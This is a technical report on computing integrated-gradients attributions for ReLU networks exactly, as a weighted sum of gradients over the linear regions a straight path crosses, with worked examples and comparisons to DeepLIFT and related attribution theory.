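# Integrated gradients as an exact sum over the linear regions of a ReLU network

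## Background: integrated gradients and the regions of a ReLU network

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's prediction among the features of its input. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and each pixel receives a signed number that gives its contribution to the score for a label such as "fireboat". Integrated gradients (IG), introduced in 2017, computes these numbers by integrating the model's gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each feature, along a path. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still rank it as the most widely used method of this kind. People usually approximate the integral by sampling, but this is unnecessary for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), because the integral reduces to a finite sum.

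### Why the gradient at the input can mislead

In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value. The gradient is the closest thing a deep network has to a list of coefficients, so gradient times feature value is a reasonable first attempt. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients (IG), shows that this method fails on a network with one feature and one ReLU. The network is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that.

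At x = 2, the ReLU's input is −1 and its output is 0. A small change in x leaves that output at 0, so the gradient is zero and x gets an attribution of zero. Yet x is the only feature, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the network's output from 0 to 1. Moving x back below 1 would switch the ReLU on and lower the network's output, but the derivative at x = 2 does not reflect this.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a version with two features, in effect 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) with both features at 1. The gradient is again zero, and setting either feature alone to 0 does not change the output, so deleting features one at a time also misses their effect. The same paper describes a case where the attribution is too large. For a unit ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input jumps from 0 just below x = 10 to 10.01 at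 x = 10.01, where the output is only 0.01.

The trouble in all these cases is that the gradient describes the function near one point, while attribution asks about a change between two.

### The definition

IG makes the second point explicit. It is the baseline x′, a reference input meant to represent the absence of signal: a black image for an image classifier, say, or an all-zero embedding vector for a text model. Let d = x − x′ be the displacement. The straight path from baseline to input consists of the points x′ + t d, with t running from 0 to 1, and the attribution of feature i is

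IGᵢ(x) = dᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t d) dt.

The attribution to feature i is the feature's displacement from the baseline times the average of the i-th partial derivative along the path. F is a single network output, here a logit, which is the value before softmax or sigmoid turns it into a probability. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2 and the displacement is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

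The rest of this report relies on three properties of IG. Completeness means that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). Linearity means that the attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G. Implementation invariance means that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions, even if their weights and architectures differ.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives short proofs of all three properties. Linearity holds because differentiation and integration are linear, and implementation invariance holds because the gradient depends only on the function. Completeness holds because the chain rule gives the rate of change of F along the path as the sum over i of dᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change in F. Completeness also rules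 out the failure at x = 2, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole difference in output.

Any fixed smooth path from x′ to x, straight or not, would give attributions with the same three properties, but usually different numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the simplest path and because it treats interchangeable features alike. They claimed that no other path treats such features alike. That claim has counterexamples, as reported by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who derive uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

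The choice can change the attributions. For F = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight path, so the gradient is (1, 0) and IG attributes the entire change in F to x₁. The Shapley value, which averages each feature's contribution over all orders of switching the features from baseline to input, gives 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

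### Origin, and the usual way to compute it

The formula comes from economics. Let F be the cost of serving a group of customers as a function of their demands, and let the baseline be zero demand. Each customer pays its demand times the average marginal cost of that demand, where the average is taken as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels. Economists call this the Aumann-Shapley rule, after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. Completeness here means that the payments exactly cover the cost. Sundararajan and colleagues adapted the rule to networks by letting the baseline be any input.

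The book was about games in which no single player has any weight, and its theory was applied to bills later. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Billera, Heath and Raanan first used the theory in 1978 to set telephone rates, and two papers in 1982 restated its axioms in terms of costs and prices.

The 2017 paper approximates the integral with a Riemann sum, taking the mean of the gradient at n evenly spaced points on the path. It reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, and recommends checking that the attributions add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′) and increasing n if they do not. For a translation network, which they call highly nonlinear, the same researchers used 100 to 1,000 points. Practice has changed little since. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining vision models through concepts, uses a black baseline and 50 to 300 points.

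This recipe needs to know almost nothing about F. A ReLU network has much more structure than that.

### ReLU networks, patterns and regions

A ReLU network alternates between affine maps and ReLU. Each affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, then ReLU acts on each entry separately. A final affine map after the last hidden layer produces the output. Each entry of a hidden layer is a unit, and a unit is on if the number entering its ReLU is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern at an input is the list of which units are on.

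A network with two inputs and three units is enough to show most of what happens:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 1), h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 2), F = 2h₁ − h₃.

At the input x = (4, 2), the values are h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 3, so all three units are on and F = 3.

Now hold the pattern fixed. A unit that is on passes its input through unchanged, and a unit that is off outputs zero. Both are linear operations, so no nonlinearity is left. For a network with two hidden layers, let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then

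F(x) = w D₂ (W₂ D₁ (W₁ x + b₁) + b₂) + c,

where W₁, W₂ and the row vector w hold the weights, and b₁, b₂ and c the biases. Multiplying out gives a single affine function of x with gradient w D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁. No x appears in that product, so the gradient is the same at every input with this pattern. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write out the formula for any number of layers. Nobody has to multiply the matrices by hand, because, as Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out, the product is just the network's ordinary derivative, and one gradient computation at any such input returns it.

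When all three units are on, the example network becomes F = 2(x₁ − 1) − (x₁ − 1 + 2(x₂ − 1) − 2) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 3, with gradient (1, −2). Gradient times input at (4, 2) gives 4 to x₁ and −4 to x₂. These attributions sum to 0, although the output increases from 0 at the origin to 3 at (4, 2).

A region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. The example network has seven:

| Units on | Inputs in the region | F in the region | Gradient |
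|---|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| h₁ | 1 < x₁ ≤ 3, x₂ ≤ 1 | 2x₁ − 2 | (2, 0) |
| h₂ | x₁ ≤ 1, 1 < x₂ ≤ 2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| h₁, h₂ | x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1, x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 5 | 2x₁ − 2 | (2, 0) |
| h₁, h₃ | x₁ > 3, x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + 1 | (1, 0) |
| h₂, h₃ | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ > 2 | 4 − 2x₂ | (0, −2) |
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1, x₁ + 2x₂ > 5 | x₁ − 2x₂ + 3 | (1, −2) |

Three units allow eight patterns on paper. The missing one has h₃ on and the other two off, which would require −2 > 0.

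### Why a straight path enters each region at most once

Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The proof goes layer by layer. The number entering a first-layer unit is an affine function of x, so requiring that unit to be on (or off) is a linear inequality, which restricts x to a half-space. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, its outputs are also affine in x, and so are the numbers entering the second layer. Each second-layer unit therefore adds another linear inequality, and the same argument applies to every later layer. A region is thus an intersection of half-spaces, and since half-spaces are convex, so is their intersection. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give this induction in full, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep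 ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove convexity for any piecewise-linear activation, including leaky ReLU.

Each region is convex, so if two points of a straight path lie in it, every point between them does too. The path therefore cannot leave a region and later return, and the part of the path inside a region is a single unbroken stretch.

The convexity argument depends on the whole activation pattern, because a single deep unit can switch on, off and on again along a straight line. In the example network, h₃ is on at (0, 2.5) and (3.5, 0) but off at their midpoint, (1.75, 1.25). This is consistent with convexity because the endpoints have different first-layer patterns and so belong to different regions.

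Many authors define a linear region by the function rather than by pattern, as a connected set on which the network is one affine map. Such sets need not be convex. For example, one network in the paper by Stargalla and colleagues computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), which equals −y on a wedge of 225 degrees, so a straight path can leave the wedge and return. They find six non-equivalent definitions in the literature, and this small network has between three and seven regions depending on the definition. A minor drawback of defining regions by pattern is that neighbouring regions sometimes share the same affine map, as the first and third rows of the table do, so a path can cross a boundary where the gradient does not change.

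A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so a path meets finitely many regions, though the number can be large. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with carefully chosen weights, one input and four units per layer, whose output zigzags 4ᴸ times between 0 and 1 after L layers. A path from input 0 to input 1 crosses every slope. Hanin and Rolnick prove, under mild conditions on random weights and biases, that for a network with a single input the expected number of regions in an interval of fixed length grows at most in proportion to the number of units. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and found that the number of regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space changed little during training.

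### Layers that keep the structure

The same description fits several common components besides fully connected layers. A convolution is a linear map that reuses its weights across positions. Batch normalization at inference is affine, since it scales and shifts each value by stored constants. Average pooling is linear. Skip connections only add earlier values to later ones, and the example network already has one, since 2h₁ goes to the output without passing through h₃.

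Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of values, is not linear, but it can be written with ReLUs because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The activation pattern must then also record which value is the largest, and the conditions on x remain linear inequalities. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) lists convolutional, residual and both kinds of pooling layers as piecewise affine, and *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves that any finite composition of such layers is continuous and piecewise linear. Many image classifiers are therefore piecewise linear from input to logits, but transformers are not, because of attention.

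Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) observed in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* that, for a piecewise-linear network, the path from baseline to input splits into finitely many stretches, each inside one linear region. The gradient is constant on each stretch, so the integrand in the definition of IG is a step function of t, and the integral is a finite sum with one term per stretch.

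## How the integral becomes a finite sum

Follow the path from the baseline x′ to the input x and write down each fraction t at which some unit switches on or off: t₁ < t₂ < … < tₘ₋₁. Add the two ends as t₀ = 0 and tₘ = 1. Piece k runs from tₖ₋₁ to tₖ, and the gradient on it has the constant value gₖ. Adding width times height over the pieces gives

IGᵢ(x) = dᵢ × Σₖ (tₖ − tₖ₋₁) gₖᵢ,

where k runs from 1 to m and gₖᵢ is the i-th entry of gₖ. The gradient may not exist at the crossings themselves. That does no harm, because an integrand's values at finitely many points have no effect on the integral. One gradient computation per piece is enough, at the midpoint or anywhere else inside it, and Sotoudeh and Thakur were the first to carry this out for trained networks.

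The widths are positive and add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of gradients, and each region's weight is the share of the path that lies inside it. A region that contains a hundredth of the path therefore has weight 0.01, even if most of the training data falls there, and a region that borders on x but lies off the path has weight zero.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, read IG in the same way and apply this reading to classifiers. If F is the difference between two class logits, its sign gives the decision, and the gradient in each region is perpendicular to the plane where that region's affine map equals zero. This plane is part of the real decision boundary only where it passes through the region, which it often does not. In the example network, F = x₁ + 1 in the region where only h₁ and h₃ are on,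 which is zero at x₁ = −1, but the region starts at x₁ = 3. So IG averages gradients perpendicular to many planes, some of which are not part of the decision boundary anywhere. Wang and colleagues worry that a path from a distant baseline crosses regions whose planes have little bearing on the decision at x.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) also derives a sum over regions for ReLU networks, but in its formula every region of the input space can contribute. Each region's term is the network's output at the region's centre of mass, multiplied by a weight that the user chooses for each feature. With one natural choice of weights, the attribution of x₁ is the average output when x₁ is fixed and the other features vary over all their possible values. The formula satisfies linearity but not completeness. IG uses the network's slopes instead of its output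 values, and only along one line.

The path must cross region boundaries rather than run along them, because the sum requires a gradient at almost every point of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for any continuous F that is differentiable almost everywhere in input space. ReLU networks meet that condition, but every point of a path can still be an exception, because a line has no area. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two features are equal everywhere on this path, so neither partial derivative exists at any point on it.

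### Completeness, one piece at a time

The finite sum gives a proof of completeness that uses only algebra and the continuity of F. Let zₖ = x′ + tₖd be the point at fraction tₖ. Along piece k the input moves by (tₖ − tₖ₋₁)d, and F is affine with gradient gₖ, so

F(zₖ) − F(zₖ₋₁) = (tₖ − tₖ₋₁) gₖ · d,

where the dot product gₖ · d multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Now add these equations over all the pieces. On the left, every intermediate value of F appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves F(x) − F(x′). On the right, the terms that contain dᵢ add up to IGᵢ, so the total is the sum of the attributions.

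Continuity matters because it makes the output at the end of one piece equal the output at the start of the next. For example, a function that is 0 up to x = 1 and 1 after it has zero gradient on both pieces of the path from 0 to 2, so its attribution is zero even though its output rises by 1. The sum has no term for the jump at x = 1. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output changes only along the pieces.

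Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, use the same sum over regions to study HaMI, a detector of false answers from language models. HaMI takes the vectors that the language model computes internally for the words of an answer, and multiplies each vector h by 1 + p before a small ReLU network scores it. The number p is larger when the language model, asked repeatedly, tends to give answers with the same meaning. If no unit of the small network switches on or off during the scaling, the score changes by p times a fixed sensitivity, which is the dot product of the gradient with h. If units do switch, the score changes by p times the average sensitivity of the regions crossed, weighted by each region's share of the path from h to (1 + p)h, which Fujikawa and Sato call its "residence time".

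### The example network from baseline (0, 0)

In the example network, F = 2h₁ − h₃. The path from (0, 0) to (4, 2) consists of the points (4t, 2t), and the displacement is d = (4, 2).

The unit h₁ switches on when x₁ = 4t passes 1, at t = 1/4. The unit h₂ switches on when x₂ = 2t passes 1, at t = 1/2. After that, the number entering h₃, which is h₁ + 2h₂ − 2, equals (4t − 1) + 2(2t − 1) − 2 = 8t − 5 and turns positive at t = 5/8. Before t = 1/2 it is at most −1, so h₃ switches only once. The path therefore has four pieces:

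| Piece | Share of path | Gradient | Added to x₁ | Added to x₂ | Change in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/4 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 to 5/8 | 1/8 | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5/8 to 1 | 3/8 | (1, −2) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

The average gradient is (1.125, −0.75), and multiplying it by the displacement gives IG = (4.5, −1.5). The attributions add up to 3, which equals F(4, 2) − F(0, 0). Gradient times displacement gives (4, −4) because it uses the last region's gradient for the whole path, and in that region the output is constant along the path.

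The output stays at 3 throughout the last piece, from t = 5/8 onwards, because the rise in x₁ adds 1.5 and the rise in x₂ subtracts 1.5. Yet the whole attribution of x₂ comes from this piece. Omitting it by mistake would give (3, 0), which also adds up to 3. Completeness is a useful check, but it cannot detect an error that cancels between features.

The crossing at t = 1/2 changes the activation pattern, but the gradient stays at (2, 0). Merging the two pieces around it into one of width 3/8 would therefore give the same attributions. Including an extra crossing like this only adds some computation, but missing a crossing can make the attributions wrong.

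### What happens to the gradient at a crossing

In the example, the jumps in the gradient are (2, 0) at t = 1/4, (0, 0) at t = 1/2 and (−1, −2) at t = 5/8. At these points the path meets the lines x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, which have normal vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Each jump is a multiple of that line's normal vector, with factors 2, 0 and −1.

Continuity forces this in every ReLU network. Suppose that a single unit switches at a crossing, and that near the crossing the number entering this unit is v · y + a at input y. The boundary is the set where v · y + a = 0, and v is its normal. Let the network be g · y + b on the near side and g′ · y + b′ on the far side. Since F has no gap, the two expressions agree at every boundary point near the crossing. Take two such points, y and z, and subtract one equation from the other:

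(g′ − g) · (y − z) = 0.

The difference y − z can point in any direction within the boundary, so the jump g′ − g is perpendicular to all of these directions. Only multiples of v are perpendicular to all of them, so g′ − g = cv for some number c. Because the two linear functions agree on the boundary, b′ − b = ca. Where the path meets several boundaries at one point, the jump is a sum of multiples of their normal vectors.

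This argument gives only the direction of the jump. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) also gives its size. A region's gradient is a product of matrices, and switching one unit changes a single diagonal entry in one of them. If u is the derivative of F with respect to that unit's output, with all later units held in their current states, the product changes by uv when the unit switches on and by −uv when it switches off.

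In the example, h₁ reaches the output with weight 2 while h₃ is off, which gives the jump 2 × (1, 0). h₂ reaches the output only through h₃, which is still off at t = 1/2, so u = 0 and the gradient does not change. h₃ enters the output with weight −1, which gives the jump −1 × (1, 2).

If the normal has a zero in position i, the crossing does not change the i-th partial derivative. A first-layer convolutional unit depends only on a small patch of the image, so its switching can change the derivatives only for pixels in that patch. But a deep unit may depend on the whole image, so its switching can change all the derivatives at once.

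The other fact is that the slope of F along the path, g · d, changes by u times the size of v · d whether a unit switches on or off. This is because a unit switches on when its input is rising (v · d > 0) and off when its input is falling (v · d < 0). So a unit that raises the output bends the graph of F upwards at every switch, and a unit that lowers the output bends it downwards. In the example, the slope along the path is 0, then 8 on two pieces, then 0 again.

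Max-pooling follows the same pattern. Armenta shows that when the largest value in a pooling window moves from one entry to another, the gradient jumps by a multiple of the difference between the two entries' gradients. This difference is normal to the boundary where the two entries tie.

### IG as a correction to the gradient at x

The weighted average collects terms by piece. Collecting them by crossing gives a second formula, which shows how IG departs from the gradient at x. In the sum of (tₖ − tₖ₋₁)gₖ, each crossing fraction tₖ appears twice, once in +tₖgₖ and once in −tₖgₖ₊₁. Let Jₖ = gₖ₊₁ − gₖ be the gradient jump at that crossing. The two terms combine to −tₖJₖ. Only the ends are left, and since t₀ = 0 and tₘ = 1, they contribute gₘ. Hence

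IGᵢ(x) = dᵢ × (gₘᵢ − Σₖ tₖ Jₖᵢ),

where k now runs over the crossings, from 1 to m − 1, and gₘ is the gradient in the last region, the one that the path is in when it arrives at x.

| Crossing t | Unit that switches on | Jump J | t × J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | h₁ | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| 1/2 | h₂ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 5/8 | h₃ | (−1, −2) | (−0.625, −1.25) |
| Sum | | (1, −2) | (−0.125, −1.25) |

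Subtracting (−0.125, −1.25) from the endpoint gradient (1, −2) gives (1.125, −0.75), the same average as before, and so IG = (4.5, −1.5) again.

The factor tₖ is the fraction of the path before the crossing. A jump just before x contributes fully to the gradient at x but affects only a small part of the path, so the formula subtracts almost all of it. A jump just after the baseline needs almost no correction because it affects almost the whole path. This is why gradient times displacement can be badly wrong for x₂ in the example. The derivative for x₂ jumps by −2 at t = 5/8, so the formula has to subtract five eighths of that jump. Equivalently, IG can start from the gradient at the baseline and add (1 − tₖ)Jₖ for each crossing.

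IG equals gradient times input when the network has no biases and the baseline is the all-zero input. In that case, multiplying x by a positive t multiplies the input to every unit by t, so no unit switches between the baseline and x, and the path has only one piece. With a zero baseline, any difference between the two methods therefore comes from the biases.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a related result for smooth functions. If an attribution method has completeness and linearity and gives zero to features that the function ignores, its attribution equals the gradient at a chosen point times the displacement, plus the attribution of a remainder. If the method also satisfies a continuity assumption, they can bound the remainder's attribution by the size of the function's second derivatives. They propose extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the network slightly.

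A kink has no finite second derivative, so the extension's bound grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a ReLU network's attributions stay close to gradient times displacement. The jump formula gives IG's remainder exactly. In the example, it adds a remainder of (0.5, 2.5) to a gradient term of (4, −4), a large correction for x₂.

### What IG leaves out

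A region's affine map consists of a gradient and a constant, and both can differ between the baseline and x. IG averages the gradients but does not use the constants. A theorem by Armenta quantifies how much of the change between two inputs IG captures.

Armenta records the affine map at an input x as a row of numbers. For each feature the row has the partial derivative times the feature's value, gᵢxᵢ, and at the end it has the constant b. The entries add up to F(x). (For a network with several outputs there is one such row per output, and the rows together make up what Armenta calls the knowledge matrix.) The theorem compares the rows at two inputs, which here are the baseline and x. The change from one row to the other is the sum of two parts:

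- the IG attributions, with 0 in the place of the constant
- one row for each crossing, whose entries add up to 0

The proof is based on how each entry changes along the path. On piece k, the gradient and the constant stay fixed while the input moves by (tₖ − tₖ₋₁)d, so the i-th entry changes by (tₖ − tₖ₋₁)gₖᵢdᵢ. Summed over all the pieces, these changes equal IGᵢ. At crossing k, the input stays fixed at zₖ while the gradient and the constant jump. The i-th entry changes by Jₖᵢ times the i-th coordinate of zₖ, and the last entry changes by the jump in the constant. At each crossing, the changes in all the entries add up to zero because F has the same value on both sides.

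| | x₁ | x₂ | Constant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IG | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Crossing at 1/4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Crossing at 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing at 5/8 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Row at (4, 2) | 4 | −4 | 3 | 3 |

The IG part accounts for the whole change in output. The crossing part contains all the change in the gradient and the constant, but it adds nothing to the change in output, so no completeness check can reveal it. Armenta describes it as a remainder that IG "has no name for".

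As a result, IG attributions do not determine how the network behaves near x. At the input (4, 2), the example network and the linear function G = 1.125x₁ − 0.75x₂ both output 3 and have attributions (4.5, −1.5) from baseline (0, 0). But raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers the output of G by 0.075 and that of the network by 0.2. IG can help explain how the output came to be 3 rather than 0, but finding the effect of a small change to x₂ requires the gradient at x, which IG averages with the other gradients along the path.

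The individual crossing rows depend on where each feature's scale has its zero. If x₁ were measured from 1 instead of 0, the crossing at 1/4 would happen at x₁ = 0, and its row would be (0, 0, 0) instead of (2, 0, −2). IG would stay the same as long as the baseline moved with the scale. The gradient jump (2, 0) would also stay the same, so it is safer to report than the row.

Armenta also measured how far the rows move in practice on the pretrained image classifiers ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. The experiment paired images with copies altered by six methods for fooling a classifier. For each pair, Armenta divided the squared change in the logits by the squared change in the knowledge matrix. Changing a single pixel without leaving the region gives a ratio of exactly 1. For the altered images, the median ratio was at most 0.23 for every combination of network and method. The change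 in the logits alone thus greatly understates the change in the local affine maps. Armenta conjectures that crossings between regions are responsible, but the experiment does not show this, because the effects of different pixels can also cancel within a region.

The two rows also give some information about the path between them with little extra computation. If the constants differ, as 0 and 3 do in the example, the path must have crossed at least one boundary. If they are equal, the path may still have crossed boundaries. Armenta followed a path through a network without biases that had 19 crossings and no change in the constant. In a network without max-pooling, the number of units whose state differs between the two inputs is a lower bound on the number of switches along the path, and the two numbers are both even or both odd. In the example, both numbers are three. The number of differing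 units does not include a unit that switches on and off again, and one small network in Armenta's tests had four switches but only two units that differed at the ends.

The theorem assumes that the path crosses boundaries transversally, passing through them instead of running along them, and that only one unit or pooling window switches at each crossing. For a network with one hidden layer, the boundaries are finitely many hyperplanes, and a standard argument shows that almost every pair of inputs satisfies the assumption. In deeper networks, a unit's boundary bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. The argument would have to cover each flat part separately, which Armenta has not done, so the assumption remains a hypothesis for deep networks. Exact duplicates of a unit violate it because they always switch together. Such duplicates can occur in pruned networks or in networks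 that share weights between units. Armenta screened for duplicates in the experiments and relied on randomly drawn pairs of inputs to avoid tangential crossings.

The one-at-a-time condition matters less for IG than the other condition. If several units switch at the same point, the jump is no longer a multiple of a single normal, but F is still continuous there, so the entries of the crossing row still add up to zero and the IG part is unchanged. A path that runs along a boundary is a more serious problem, as the example of max(x₁, x₂) showed.

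## One hidden layer and several: how long units are active together

The finite sum needs a list of all the crossings in order. A network with one hidden layer does not need this list, because each unit can be treated separately. Write the network as

F(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ ReLU(vⱼ · x + aⱼ) + c,

where vⱼ and aⱼ are the weights and bias of unit j, and uⱼ is its weight in the output. Let z′ⱼ and zⱼ be the numbers entering its ReLU at the baseline and at x. Along the straight path this number changes linearly from z′ⱼ to zⱼ, so it crosses zero at most once.

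A unit adds uⱼvⱼᵢ to the i-th partial derivative of F while it is on, and nothing while it is off. If sⱼ is the share of the path on which unit j is on, averaging over the path gives

IGᵢ(x) = dᵢ × Σⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵢ sⱼ.

The unit's values at the two ends determine this share. As t runs from 0 to 1, the unit's output changes at the rate z − z′ while it is on and stays at zero while it is off. Its total change is therefore (z − z′)s, and

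s = (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′)) / (z − z′).

Suppose z goes from −1 to 3, as it does for h₁ in the example network between (0, 0) and (4, 2). It passes zero a quarter of the way along, so the unit is active for 3/4 of the path, and the formula gives (3 − 0)/(3 + 1) = 3/4. The share is also 3/4 if z goes from 3 to −1. It is 1 if z is positive at both ends and 0 if z is negative at both ends.

Running the network on two inputs gives all the shares, and one backward pass then gives every feature's attribution. If a thousand units switched at different points, summing over the pieces would instead require 1,001 gradients.

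The formula becomes 0/0 when z = z′. The unit's input is then constant along the path, so the share is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Such a unit can still contribute to the attributions. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the input stays at 1, and the attributions are 1 and −1. A program that replaced 0/0 with 0 would wrongly return (0, 0), which also sums to 0. If z = z′ = 0, the path runs along the unit's boundary and the share is undefined.

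The same reasoning works for other activation functions. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that, for a single unit with any differentiable activation, IG divides the change in output among the features in proportion to wᵢdᵢ, the weight times the displacement.

ReLU's single kink does not affect the integral, so the result also holds for ReLU units. A feature with zero weight gets zero attribution, so a unit with few non-zero weights has few non-zero attributions.

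*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses this formula to bound how much IG can change when the input moves slightly. The bound contains the activation's largest second derivative, so it sets no limit for ReLU. For a ReLU unit with z′ = −1, the share equals z/(z + 1) for positive z, so it rises gradually from 0, whereas the gradient at x jumps as soon as z passes zero. If z′ = 0, the share also jumps, from 0 to 1.

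### The same share in DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, an attribution method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2017, explains the difference between the outputs at an input and at a baseline, as IG does. It runs the network on both and assigns each operation a multiplier, the change in its output per unit of change in its input. For a linear operation, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, DeepLIFT's rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input, which gives the share s. A backward pass then combines the multipliers as backpropagation combines derivatives, and multiplying the result by the displacement gives the attributions.

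For one hidden layer, this is the closed form above, so DeepLIFT and IG agree. Both also correct the attribution for ReLU(x − 10), where gradient times input gave 10.01 at x = 10.01. From baseline 0, the unit is active on 0.01/10.01 of the path, so the attribution is 0.01, which is the unit's output.

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend replacing the quotient by the gradient when z is close to z′, to avoid dividing by a very small number. For a ReLU, the replacement is exact if z and z′ have the same sign. But if z goes from −0.001 to 0.001, the share is 1/2 and the gradient is 0 or 1. It is safer to check the signs first and divide only when they differ.

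The function min(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so it needs only one hidden unit. DeepLIFT and IG both give all the credit to the smaller feature, which Shrikumar and colleagues consider misleading. DeepLIFT's alternative rule, RevealCancel, splits the change in a unit's input into its positive and negative parts and averages the effect of each part over the two orders of adding them. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), the ReLU's input changes by +1 and −3. Adding the +1 first raises the ReLU's output by 1, and adding it second has no effect, so the average is 1/2. Each feature then gets 1/2, which is also its Shapley value. RevealCancel can therefore differ from IG even with a single hidden unit. Below, DeepLIFT means the version with the rescale rule.

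### Chains of units in deeper networks

The input to a second-layer unit can change slope wherever a first-layer unit switches, so it need not be linear in t. The second-layer unit may therefore switch several times, and its input values at the two ends of the path no longer determine how long it is on.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the gradient as a sum over chains, the routes that lead from a feature through connected units to the output. Each chain contributes the product of its weights times the product of its units' derivatives. A ReLU's derivative is 1 or 0, so a chain contributes only while all its units are on. Averaging over the path gives

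IGᵢ(x) = dᵢ × Σₚ ωₚ αₚ,

where p runs over the chains that start at feature i, ωₚ is the product of the weights on the chain, and αₚ is its joint activity, the share of the path on which all its units are on at once.

Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT has the same form, except that the product of the units' separate multipliers replaces αₚ. The chain formula is useful for comparing the methods but impractical for computing IG in a large network. With three fully connected hidden layers of 100 units each, a million chains start at every feature. The sum over pieces avoids listing them because each piece's gradient already includes all the chains.

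### The example network under both methods

On the path from (0, 0) to (4, 2), h₁ has a multiplier of 0.75. The input to h₂ goes from −1 to 1, which gives a multiplier of 0.5, and the input to h₃ goes from −2 to 3, which gives 0.6. But h₃ is on only for the last 0.375 of the path, from t = 5/8. Both h₁ and h₂ are on by then, so each is on together with h₃ for that whole time.

| Chain | Product of weights | Joint activity (IG) | Product of multipliers (DeepLIFT) |
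|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, h₁, output | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x₁, h₁, h₃, output | −1 | 0.375 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 |
| x₂, h₂, h₃, output | −2 | 0.375 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |

DeepLIFT gives x₁ an attribution of 4 × (2 × 0.75 − 0.45) = 4.2 and x₂ an attribution of 2 × (−2 × 0.3) = −1.2. Using joint activity instead gives the IG values, 4.5 and −1.5.

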